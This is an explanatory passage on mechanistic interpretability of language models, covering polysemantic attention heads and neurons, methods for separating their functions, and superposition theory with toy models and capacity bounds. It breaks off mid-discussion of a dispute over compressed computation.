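Attention heads that take part in several tasks may be common. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimated that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small perform at least two tasks, because the latents most associated with each of these heads looked unrelated. As a check, the researchers built prompts for two tasks of head 10.2 and removed each head in layer 10 in turn. Removing 10.2 hurt performance the most on both tasks. This confirms that the head matters for both, but the result would be the same if the head performed a single operation useful for both tasks.

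*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found attention heads that, when adjusted, improved translation for several language pairs and grammatical problems. It suggests that these heads output something useful for all of these tasks, but leaves testing this to future work.

Luger and colleagues tried to determine whether two heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 each perform one operation or several. Earlier work had described one of them as measuring the width of the current line. On ordinary text, it also linked the two tokens of a year (from "776" back to "1" in 1776) and the pieces of a long word (from "ability" back to "interpret"). The researchers collected the pairs of tokens for which the head wrote its largest outputs, then looked for the main directions of variation in its queries, keys and outputs. The three behaviours formed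 separate clusters in the queries, keys and outputs alike, so the head probably performs three operations. But the clusters did not reveal which years the head responds to. When the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, it attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

The second head helps to answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct option and copying its label. On other text it did something similar with sentiment labels and speakers in a dialogue, but entirely different features were active. Its activations formed one continuous cloud. The feature for "correct answer" was nearly at right angles to other "this is the relevant content" features in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them close together, so the head responds similarly to features that the rest of the model keeps separate. The researchers' best guess is that the head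 performs one operation, though they checked only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test.

The clusters alone wouldn't have been enough, because activations can separate along directions that have no effect on the attention score, or overlap in the main directions and separate in others. Surveys of attention by position have a related problem, because a head like the multiple-choice one could perform a single operation and still attend at many different distances. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted each head's attention into twelve categories, such as the previous token or the token after an earlier copy. With attention sinks left out, the median head's largest category held less than a quarter of its attention. This suggests a mixture of operations but doesn't establish one.

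### One behaviour spread over several heads

The opposite problem is a behaviour that several heads produce together. What a head copies from a token depends only on that token, which is why the one-layer model described earlier mixed up "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". If the right output depends on two earlier tokens together, several heads can each attend to one of them, and their outputs can reinforce or cancel each other. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* trained a one-layer model on a task of this kind to test whether it would use several heads together to produce the answer.

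The evidence from real language models is indirect. *Progress on Attention*, a preliminary report by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues from Anthropic, describes training a substitute for an attention layer in an 18-layer model. Each feature in the substitute could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When the researchers restricted each feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. The researchers also found signs of features spread across layers.

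This suggests that heads share work, but that conclusion depends on how well the substitute describes the original layer. Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that they still had no confirmed example in a real language model of a behaviour that can be understood only by looking at several heads together.

They also point out that a head can be polysemantic without sharing its operations with other heads. A neuron writes along a single direction, so later layers can't use its output alone to determine which of its meanings is active. A head can write in many directions, so it can put the outputs of two operations in different ones. A researcher can then, in principle, separate the operations without looking at any other head.

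### Separating the uses of a shared head

A cross-task ablation table is a sensible first check. It has a row for each task and a column for each unit or circuit removed. It should include some tasks apparently unrelated to those under study, and a column for random units of the same type. If removing a unit hurts performance on every task, the unit probably serves a general function. If removing it hurts only a few related tasks, it may perform one operation or several, and the researcher has to divide it further.

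One way to study an attention head that takes part in several tasks is to divide its activity by type of input, as Janiak and colleagues did. The researcher groups the positions where the head is active by its attention pattern there, then ablates the head at one group of positions at a time.

Another way is to divide the head's output into subspaces and remove one at a time. Here is an invented example with two heads that each help copy repeated text and complete acronyms. The numbers are the model's accuracy.

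| Removed | Head P, copying | Head P, acronyms | Head Q, copying | Head Q, acronyms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Whole head | 50% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Subspace 1 | 51% | 79% | 51% | 41% |
| Subspace 2 | 89% | 41% | 89% | 79% |

Removing head P entirely gives the same result as removing head Q entirely. But head P uses subspace 1 for copying and subspace 2 for acronyms, so it has two separable functions. Head Q uses subspace 1 for both tasks, which is consistent with either a single operation or two operations whose directions overlap.

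Researchers often get candidate subspaces from the head's own weights. If we leave out the scaling factor, the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^{\top}\Omega\, x_j$, where $\Omega = W_Q^{\top}W_K$. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into simple pieces, gives

$$x_i^{\top}\Omega\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j).$$

Each term depends on one direction at the current position and another at the earlier one. If one term is large on copying prompts and a different one is large on acronym prompts, the head's attention probably has a different cause in each task.

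Some evidence suggests that these pieces are meaningful. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) cites several studies in which the features that a head uses lay close to its singular vectors. *Beyond Components* (2025) split up head 9.6, one of the name movers described earlier, and reported separate directions for different functions, including one that tracks which entities are prominent. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) labels each singular vector separately, so one head can have several labels.

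The method is limited because singular vectors are always at right angles to one another, while a network's features may not be. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) adds that some heads, such as one that detects whether two tokens are identical, don't work by testing for a few directions.

A third option is to divide the head by connection, using path patching to test its effect through one later unit at a time. This can separate two uses even when they share a subspace, as long as they depend on different later units.

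A researcher can also use smaller units instead of heads and MLP blocks, but these are less consistent from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments on Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder latents and got results close to those for neurons. Average reuse was 17% for latents and 9% for neurons, compared with at least 91% on every task for heads and MLP blocks. On the name task, accuracy stayed at 100% when they removed all 256 latents that were common to at least half of the prompts, but the right name became far less likely when they removed each prompt's own top latents. They concluded that the common latents represented the sentence template and that the latents which picked out the name differed from prompt to prompt.

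### What sharing means for removing an ability

Suppose a developer wants to remove the acronym ability without harming copying. In the invented table, removing subspace 2 from head P lowers the acronym score by 39 points and the copying score by only 1. Removing either subspace from head Q would not work, because the one that matters for acronyms matters just as much for copying. The developer would instead have to change what triggers head Q on acronym prompts, or what later units do with its output. If the acronym ability depends on general-purpose mechanisms, removing them would damage almost all of the model's abilities.

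Li and Subramani warn that editing particular weight matrices to change one fact may affect other behaviours that rely on the same matrices. Their results apply less directly to methods that change a direction in activation space.

Removing smaller units, such as neurons, makes the damage more selective but can still harm other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neuron circuit eliminated all accuracy on addition and 55–72% of accuracy on the three multiple-choice tasks. Removing another task's neuron circuit still reduced accuracy on these tasks by 26–31%. An edit that spares the other abilities a developer tests may therefore still harm untested ones.

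The ability may also come back, because other heads can take over when the usual ones are missing, as the backup name movers did. The inhibition heads in GPT-2 medium did nothing useful on the colour task until Merullo and colleagues redirected the heads' attention, so heads outside a task's circuit may still be able to help with it.

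## Finding out why a neuron responds to unrelated things

Single neurons raise the same problem as shared heads. A neuron may respond to cat faces and car bonnets, or to dozens of phrases with nothing obvious in common. Calling the neuron polysemantic describes this but doesn't explain it, and what to do next depends on the explanation. If two features simply lie along directions that are rotated relative to the neuron axes, a change of axes separates them. If the layer represents more features than it has neurons, no change of axes will separate them all. If the neuron responds to a single concept that the researcher hasn't recognised, there is nothing to separate.

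It isn't always clear which inputs count as unrelated. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues as the earliest mention of the phenomenon it could find in machine learning. That paper describes "multifaceted" neurons, which fire for many types of input. "Polysemantic" is a narrower term, because the inputs that activate a multifaceted neuron may be related. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a clear criterion for artificial data: if two features vary independently and don't interact in the process that generates the data, a neuron that combines them is polysemantic. Real text doesn't come with a list of independent features, so researchers have to use their judgement.

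### Establishing what the neuron responds to

Sparse probing is a quick way to find neurons that may track a particular concept. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used it to look for over 100 features in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A $k$-sparse probe is a linear probe that can use at most $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, it finds the single neuron that best predicts the feature.

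The probe's errors also help show what the neuron represents. Precision is the share of the probe's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases it catches. High recall with low precision means the neuron fires for more than the labelled feature, either because it represents something broader or because it is polysemantic. High precision with low recall suggests the neuron represents something narrower, such as French nouns rather than French in general.

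The negative examples determine what a good score means. If a dataset contains only the names of politicians and non-politicians, a neuron for "politician" scores the same as one for anything political. If the negatives are random words, the politician neuron scores about the same as one for people in general.

A good score therefore only makes a neuron a candidate. Researchers usually look next at the inputs that activate it most, but these can mislead. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest Pythia model fires on "prime factors", "International Coven" and a wide variety of other phrases. When Gurnee and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens for its strongest activations, 16 of the top 20 were on the letters "he" in German words beginning "Schönhe". Looking only at those 20 would miss nearly everything else the neuron responds to.

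It is safer to sample from the whole range of activation and to calculate the average activation for each token in the vocabulary. Some neurons that seemed to detect athletes in a particular sport actually fired on most words connected with that sport. The "hockey" neuron seemed to respond to Canadian things in general.

Raw activation counts matter as well. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and most of the rest were on section headings. To see how this can happen, suppose a corpus of 10 million tokens has 1,000 tokens in paper titles and 1,200 in section headings, and the neuron fires on all of these and nothing else. A test set of 1,000 title tokens and 1,000 random others will probably contain no heading tokens, so precision looks perfect. Over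 the whole corpus, precision is 1,000/2,200, or 45%.

The researcher should also try several datasets. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes the case mentioned earlier, in which a convincing pattern disappeared on new data. A neuron could seem to encode one simple concept when it encoded something far more complex. The same was true of linear combinations of neurons, so changing the axes would not have removed the problem.

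Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and partly to the datasets, which cover only a narrow range of possible sentences. A neuron that responds to several kinds of sentence can look simple on a dataset that contains only one of them.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used a quick check for this, counting how many sub-collections of the training text a neuron's top examples come from. In every case, the examples came from at least two, which is reassuring but not a demanding test.

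Ablation then shows which responses affect the model's predictions. Gurnee and colleagues set a neuron that fired on French text to zero in the smallest Pythia model, which has about 12,000 neurons. Prediction error rose by 8% on French and barely changed on other text. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, removing one such neuron raised the error on French by only 0.2%. For a polysemantic neuron, it makes sense to measure the damage separately for each group of inputs. If removing a cat-and-car neuron harms predictions about cats but not about cars, its response to cars may be a side effect that later layers don't use.

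Finally, multiplying the neuron's output weights by the unembedding shows which next tokens the neuron makes more likely. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence. The neurons raised the scores of most capitalised words, especially ones like "Finally" and "However", and lowered most lowercase ones. The lowercase exceptions included "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help to write web addresses, a use that would not have been obvious from the inputs alone.

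### Five explanations and their tests

If the neuron still responds to unrelated things after these checks, there are at least five possible explanations.

| Explanation | Test | Supporting result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The layer represents more features than it has neurons | Read many known features from the layer | The features outnumber the neurons, and their readings interfere |
| The features are rotated away from the neurons | Find a direction for each feature and measure the angles | The directions are at right angles and don't outnumber the neurons |
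| Initialisation and training put features together by accident | Retrain from different random weights, with neurons to spare | Neurons still share features, but the combinations change |
| The neuron tracks one concept that nobody has recognised | Guess the concept and predict the response to new kinds of input | The predictions hold, including for near misses |
| The code is nonlinear | Compare what happens at different strengths of activation | Different strengths have different meanings |

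### Two features rotated by 45 degrees

The earlier cat-and-car example is a case of rotation. Suppose that a layer has two neurons, and that "cat" and "car" are directions of length 1 at 45° to the neuron axes. "Cat" is (0.71, 0.71) and "car" is (0.71, −0.71), where 0.71 is approximately $1/\sqrt{2}$. If $c$ and $k$ are the strengths of the two features, the neurons' activations are

$$n_1 = \frac{c + k}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{c - k}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

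| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat only | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Car only | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Both | 1.41 | 0 |

Each neuron responds to both features with magnitude 0.71, so both neurons look polysemantic. But the dot product of the two feature directions is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the features don't overlap. Rotating the axes back gives $c = (n_1 + n_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $k = (n_1 - n_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which recover both strengths exactly, even when both features are present. The layer holds two features in two dimensions, so there is no superposition.

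*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by the angles between feature directions instead of by how neurons respond, because a rotation changes the neurons' responses but not the angles.

A neuron can end up responding to unrelated features if those features rarely occur together. Neurons' nonlinear functions create pressure during training to align features with individual neurons, but misalignment does the most harm when both features are present. If that seldom happens, training does little to correct it.

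ReLU neurons are more restricted because they can't output negative values such as −0.71. If both neurons are off when neither feature is present, their activations for each feature are zero or positive, and so is every term in the dot product. The terms can sum to zero only if each one is zero, so neither neuron responds to both features. A pure rotation therefore can't explain a ReLU neuron that is normally off and fires for both cats and cars.

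Even so, the layer may have no more features than neurons. If "cat" gives (1, 0.5) and "car" gives (0.5, 1), the directions aren't at right angles, but the two neurons' values are still enough to calculate the strength of each feature: $c = (4n_1 - 2n_2)/3$ for "cat" and $k = (4n_2 - 2n_1)/3$ for "car". Pure rotation is more plausible where values can have either sign, as in the residual stream, the outputs of attention heads, and the gated MLPs used in models such as Llama 3.

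### Too many features, or an accident of training

The best direct evidence for superposition in Gurnee and colleagues' work comes from compound words. They took 21 phrases, such as "social security", and looked for neurons that fire on one of the phrases but not on either of its words in other phrases. Many neurons seemed almost perfect, but when tested on more text they also fired on a variety of unrelated phrases. Three such neurons from one layer all fired on "social security", and adding their activations separated that phrase almost perfectly from everything else in the text.

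This works because the three neurons have different unrelated triggers. Suppose "social security" gives each neuron an activation of 2, for a total of 6. Another phrase may drive one of them to 5, but if the other two stay near zero, the total is only about 5. A threshold of 5.5 on the total then picks out "social security", which no single neuron could do. Phrases suit this kind of sharing because they far outnumber neurons and only one phrase of a given length can end at any token.

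A probe that needs several neurons doesn't prove superposition, because the feature could be a combination of simpler ones. "Athlete" might be covered by a separate neuron for each sport, in which case only one should fire for each athlete. "Living female footballer" might be covered by one neuron for "living", one for "female" and one for "football", all firing together. Checking which neurons fire together can rule out the first arrangement but not the second, so the researcher has to examine what else each neuron responds to.

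Gurnee and colleagues also looked for a sign of superposition in the weights. An idealised model of how neurons might detect many phrases predicted large input weights and large negative biases. They found this combination mostly in the first quarter of the layers, where the compound-word neurons were. This finding agrees with the other evidence, but it is only indirect evidence of superposition.

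If a shortage of neurons is the cause, adding neurons should help. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that it did in small artificial networks. Networks with more neurons had more monosemantic ones (neurons with a single meaning) and made smaller errors, until there were more neurons than features. After that, extra neurons reduced the error much less.

But features can share a neuron even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. Before training, random weights make some neurons slightly more responsive than others to each feature. Training strengthens these small advantages, and a penalty on the size of the weights eventually leaves each feature with a single neuron. By chance, the same neuron may end up representing both dogs and aeroplanes.

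With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, any given pair starts out with the same leading neuron with probability $1/m$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so we should expect about $n^2/2m$ collisions. In half of them the two features push the neuron in the same direction and interfere, so one has to move. In the other half, the neuron goes positive for dogs and negative for aeroplanes. The network's output uses a ReLU, which removes the negative signal, so the sharing causes no error and training leaves it alone. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore

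$$\frac{n^2}{2m} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a network of 256 neurons and 4 in a network of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range of sizes and found that the formula fitted well.

The number of polysemantic neurons also falls with width when the sharing is accidental, so a fall doesn't show that the network was short of neurons. The two explanations lead to different predictions only once neurons outnumber features, and nobody knows how many features a real language model has. Retraining from different random weights doesn't settle the question either. If the same combinations of features return, accident is unlikely, but if they change, the network may still have been short of neurons and shared them arbitrarily.

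It's also unclear how far the result applies to language models. The artificial network's inputs never contained two features at once, and its hidden neurons could take negative values, unlike ReLU neurons. If dogs and aeroplanes appeared together, their signals would cancel, so training would favour separating them. That may not matter much in practice, since most unrelated features seldom occur together.

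### An unrecognised concept, or a nonlinear code

The description "titles and headings" covers both of the paper-title neuron's apparent meanings. A researcher can test a broader description like this with inputs that fit it but are unlike any seen so far, such as newspaper headlines, and with near misses, such as short sentences in bold. The researcher couldn't predict either result from a description that only lists the known examples.

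A shared word can also make a neuron look polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that earlier studies had not checked whether the inputs that activate a neuron for several concepts contain the same word. A neuron might fire for both finance and rivers because it detects "bank". We can check by varying the word and the meaning separately. If the neuron fires on "bank" in both senses but not on "lender" or "shore", it detects the word. If it fires on "bank" and "lender" when the topic is money, it detects the meaning.

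With a nonlinear code, the meaning depends on how strongly the neuron fires. For example, activations near 1 might mean French and activations near 3 might mean computer code. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) argues for assigning concepts to ranges of activation instead of whole neurons. A histogram of activations for each concept is a good first check, because separate peaks suggest a nonlinear code.

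Another test is to multiply the activations by a constant. If features are directions, this should change how strongly features are represented, but not which ones. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* found that scaling one layer's activations in InceptionV1 changed what later layers represented. That is evidence against a purely linear code, although large changes can also push a network into states it never normally reaches.

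### How common these cases are, and whether neurons are still useful

Nobody seems to have counted how many polysemantic neurons in a language model fall under each explanation. Even their total number is uncertain. When OpenAI had GPT-4 write short descriptions of what activates about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, the descriptions captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203, under 2%. The other 98% weren't necessarily polysemantic, because a description can also score badly when GPT-4 misses the pattern.

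*Neurons Speak in Ranges* counts a GPT-2 neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active for more than one class of text. The groups of most active neurons for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. This is weak evidence of polysemanticity, because two random groups of that size would overlap by 30%, and a neuron that detects film vocabulary would be in both.

Gurnee and colleagues found many polysemantic neurons in early layers, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to one context, such as French text, US patents or the programming language Go. Exceptions made it hard to prove that these neurons had only one meaning. The French neuron also fired on French names in text written in other languages, and many of the code neurons didn't fire in comments. Any random sample could also miss a second meaning if it was rare enough.

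As models grew larger, some features gained dedicated neurons, while others hardly changed. A feature such as "all capitals" may also split, with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting, so a probe for the original feature needs more neurons.

Neuroscientists have a similar concept, mixed selectivity, for biological neurons that respond to several things. Gurnee and colleagues compare monosemantic neurons to local coding, the theory that some biological neurons respond to one very specific stimulus, such as pictures of Jennifer Aniston. They compare superposition to sparse coding, in which a small group of neurons represents a stimulus. They also note that different brain regions use different codes, as early and middle layers of artificial networks seem to. These comparisons don't explain why a particular artificial neuron is polysemantic.

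Recent work suggests that neurons are more useful than their reputation implies. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement, and that circuits built from neurons were about as small as those built from sparse autoencoder latents. It suggests that the gated MLPs in newer models may help by fitting in more features while keeping most neurons inactive. It recommends trying neurons first and comparing every new method for splitting activations against them.

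*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched ten million prompts for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that influence predictions together. One group of six neurons helps the model write "an". Removing them on prompts where "an" came next changed the predictions drastically (median KL divergence 4.99). Keeping only these six neurons and four "always on" neurons in the six MLP layers involved barely changed the predictions (median 0.053). The rest of the model, including the attention heads, stayed in place.

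These results show that a few neurons can account for part of a behaviour, but not that each neuron has only one meaning. Any of the six neurons might do something else when the next word isn't "an". Many prompts also remained unexplained, either because the search missed the right neurons or because the computation involves too many of them. Even when neurons work well as units of analysis, a reasonably complete circuit can contain too many for a person to read one by one, so researchers have to group them.

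## How a layer stores more features than it has dimensions

Two neurons can represent two features exactly, even if each neuron responds to both. With three features, at least two must overlap, because a plane has room for only two directions at right angles. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features by letting their directions overlap in this way. It is hard to test in a language model because nobody has a complete list of the model's features. So Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks on artificial data, where they could choose the features and see which direction the network used for each one.

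### The toy model

The network receives $d$ feature values, compresses them into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $d$, and tries to reconstruct the original values:

$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$, written $w_i$, is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of $h$ with the same direction, adds a bias and applies the ReLU:

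$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big).$$

The first term is the signal. The sum is the interference, which comes from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with $w_i$.

Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2.$$

Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

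Sparsity matters because features that are rarely active rarely interfere with each other. If five independent features are each active half the time, 84% of the inputs with any active feature have at least two. That share falls to 10% if each feature is active 5% of the time, and to 2% if each is active 1% of the time. The error from leaving a feature out falls in proportion to how often it is active, but the error from interference between two features falls with the square of that frequency. If features are sparse enough, storing them all with some overlap therefore produces less error than dropping some.

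The model needs the ReLU to store more than $m$ features. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version without it, which always kept the $m$ most important features and dropped the rest. In a purely linear model, storing an extra feature always adds at least as much error through interference as it removes.

### How the arrangement changes with sparsity

With the ReLU and dense data, the network also kept only the $m$ most important features. In a network with 20 features and 5 dimensions, the less important features began to share dimensions as the data became sparser, and the most important ones did so later. At first, features shared dimensions in antipodal pairs, with one feature's direction exactly the negative of the other's. With still sparser data, they formed more complicated geometric arrangements.

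To describe the shapes, Elhage and colleagues calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2},$$

where the sum includes feature $i$ itself. In an antipodal pair this gives 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. They trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and the fractions clustered at a few values:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Fraction per feature |
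| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A large network contains many such groups at right angles to one another, so a feature interferes only with the others in its group. Features shift abruptly from one arrangement to another. Five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon in two dimensions. When the researchers made one much rarer, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs, and the network dropped the fifth feature.

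### The pentagon by hand

Give the five directions length 1 and space them 72° apart. Neighbouring directions then have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.31, and the others cos 144° = −0.81. Suppose only feature 1 is active, with strength 1:

| Reading of feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dot product | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| With ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
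| With a bias of −0.31 and ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU removes the negative interference without changing the true reading. The bias removes the remaining false readings of 0.31, but it also shrinks the true reading to 0.69.

Trained networks make up for this with longer vectors. In our example, a length of about 1.2 and a bias of −0.45 give a reading of exactly 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the others. This correction is accurate only when the feature is at full strength. At strength 0.5, the reading would be 0.28 instead of 0.5.

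Now go back to vectors of length 1 and suppose that features 2 and 5 are both active, and feature 1 is not:

| Reading of feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dot product | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| With a bias of −0.31 and ReLU | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout is positive only for feature 1, which is inactive, and zero for the two active features, 2 and 5. A different readout wouldn't help, because $w_2 + w_5$ equals $0.62\,w_1$, so the activation is identical to the one for feature 1 alone at strength 0.62.

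Interference can also help. If neighbouring features 1 and 2 are both active, each adds 0.31 to the other, which exactly cancels the bias. Both read 1 and the other three read 0. So it would make sense to put features that often occur together next to each other, and features that never occur together further apart.

No other arrangement could have less total overlap. Shi and colleagues give the lower bound on this overlap. For $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the squared dot products between different directions sum to at least $d(d-m)/m$, which is 7.5 here. The pentagon's sum is exactly 7.5. Negative dot products account for 87% of it, and the ReLU removes their effect when only one feature is active.

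### Capacity depends on how the features are read

The number of features a layer can hold depends on which readouts we allow. Shi and colleagues' simplest example stores two on/off features in one dimension as $h = f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU readout recovers feature 1 as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and feature 2 as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. It makes a mistake only when both features are active, because $h$ is then zero and both seem absent. If each feature is independently active with probability $p$, the readout explains a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which is 89% at $p = 0.1$ and 99% at $p = 0.01$.

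A linear readout explains at most half of a feature's variance, however sparse the features are, because half the variance of $h$ comes from the other feature. So the network may represent a feature even if a linear probe for it does badly.

Suppose a layer stores a larger number of features, $d$, with at most $k$ active at once, and we want a readout that works for every possible combination of active features. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculated how wide the layer must be for a linear readout and compared this with earlier results for sparse optimisation. For each input, sparse optimisation searches for the feature values with the smallest total size that would produce the observed activation.

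| Readout | Width needed, roughly | If twice as many features are active |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed linear map | $k^2 \log d$ | 4 times the width |
| Sparse optimisation | $k \log (d/k)$ | About twice the width |

The $k^2$ comes from limiting the error that each active feature adds to a reading. If $k$ active features may together add an error of at most $\varepsilon$, it is enough for each to add at most $\varepsilon/k$. Random directions in $m$ dimensions typically have dot products of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so $m$ must be at least about $k^2/\varepsilon^2$. The factor $\log d$ arises because all of the many pairs of features must meet the limit. Garg and colleagues proved that no other arrangement can improve on this by much.

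The total number of features matters far less than the number active at once. Increasing the number of possible features $d$ from a thousand to a million only doubles $\log d$.

Garg and colleagues also proved that adding a bias and an activation function to each linear readout doesn't help much when each feature is either on or off. Their result covers only readouts that must work every time, so it is consistent with the two-feature example, where the ReLU readout was good on average but failed when both features were active.

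The row of the table that applies depends on how features are read from the layer. A neuron in the next layer takes one dot product and applies a nonlinearity, so the linear row is probably the better guide to what a network can use in a single step. A researcher analysing stored activations can use a slower search. The encoder of a ReLU sparse autoencoder, covered in the next section, is more like the neuron, because it computes each feature's activation with one dot product and a ReLU.

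Garg and colleagues also point out that the best direction for reading a feature may not be the one that stores it. To read one feature accurately, a layer needs a reading direction nearly at right angles to the directions that store the other features. The storage directions themselves can overlap a good deal, as in the earlier example of two neurons whose activations were (1, 0.5) for "cat" and (0.5, 1) for "car".

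### Computing with features in superposition

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores, and this takes much more room than storage.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Each neuron served one feature when the data was dense, but features shared neurons when it was sparse.

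They traced one way the sharing worked. Suppose a neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −1/2, then writes to output A with weight 1/2 and to output B with weight 2. If B is −1, the neuron's activation is 0.5, which correctly adds 1 to output B but wrongly adds 0.25 to output A. If A is 1, the activation is 2, which correctly adds 1 to output A but wrongly adds 4 to output B. A different neuron then pushes output B far below zero whenever A is positive, and the final ReLU turns that negative value into zero, so the large error does no harm.

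*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives an explicit construction for a harder task, computing the AND of every pair of on/off inputs. 1,000 inputs form 499,500 pairs, too many to give each its own neuron. Instead, each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it is active only if at least two of its inputs are on. To read "A and B", we average the activations of all the neurons connected to both.

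Suppose each neuron is connected to 10% of the inputs. If A and B are on and all other inputs are off, all the neurons in the average have activation 1, and the reading is 1. If A and C are on instead, only the 10% of these neurons that are also connected to C are active, so the reading is about 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two cases. With many inputs on at once, the false contributions would add up, so this method also needs sparse inputs.

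The construction proves that such computation is possible but is little help in estimating the size of real networks. For non-overlapping inputs, its guaranteed width grows with the eighth power of $\log d$. Shi and colleagues note that this power is about 25 billion for a million inputs.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds on how large a network must be to compute any ordered list of $q$ ANDs when only its weights can change. The same $q$ ANDs can come in $q!$ orders, and each order needs its own setting of the weights. The weights must therefore hold at least $\log_2(q!)$ bits, or roughly $q \log_2 q$. For a million ANDs, this is about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, that is 2.3 million weights, or a square matrix connecting about 1,520 neurons to 1,520 others.

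In general, $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features, although they can store exponentially many. Adler and Shavit also built a network that comes close to their limit on computation and makes no errors when at most two inputs are on.

The bound applies to a design that must be able to compute any list in the family. One particular function can need a much smaller network, which is why the construction for all pairs gets below the bound. The bound also assumes a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight.

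Neither proof shows that training finds such solutions. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* shows that the ANDs of all pairs of features can be read from suitable untrained random networks. If a probe can read "A and B" from a trained network, that is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to compute it.

### The dispute over compressed computation

To test their methods, researchers wanted a small trained network that clearly computes in superposition. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) seemed to provide one, a network with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1.

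The natural comparison is a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the other 50. An ignored input produces no error when it is negative, because the correct output is then zero, and an average error of 1/3 when it is positive. The average error is therefore 1/6 for each ignored input and 1/12, or 0.083, over all 100 inputs. The trained network's error was lower, which suggested that it was computing more than 50 ReLUs.

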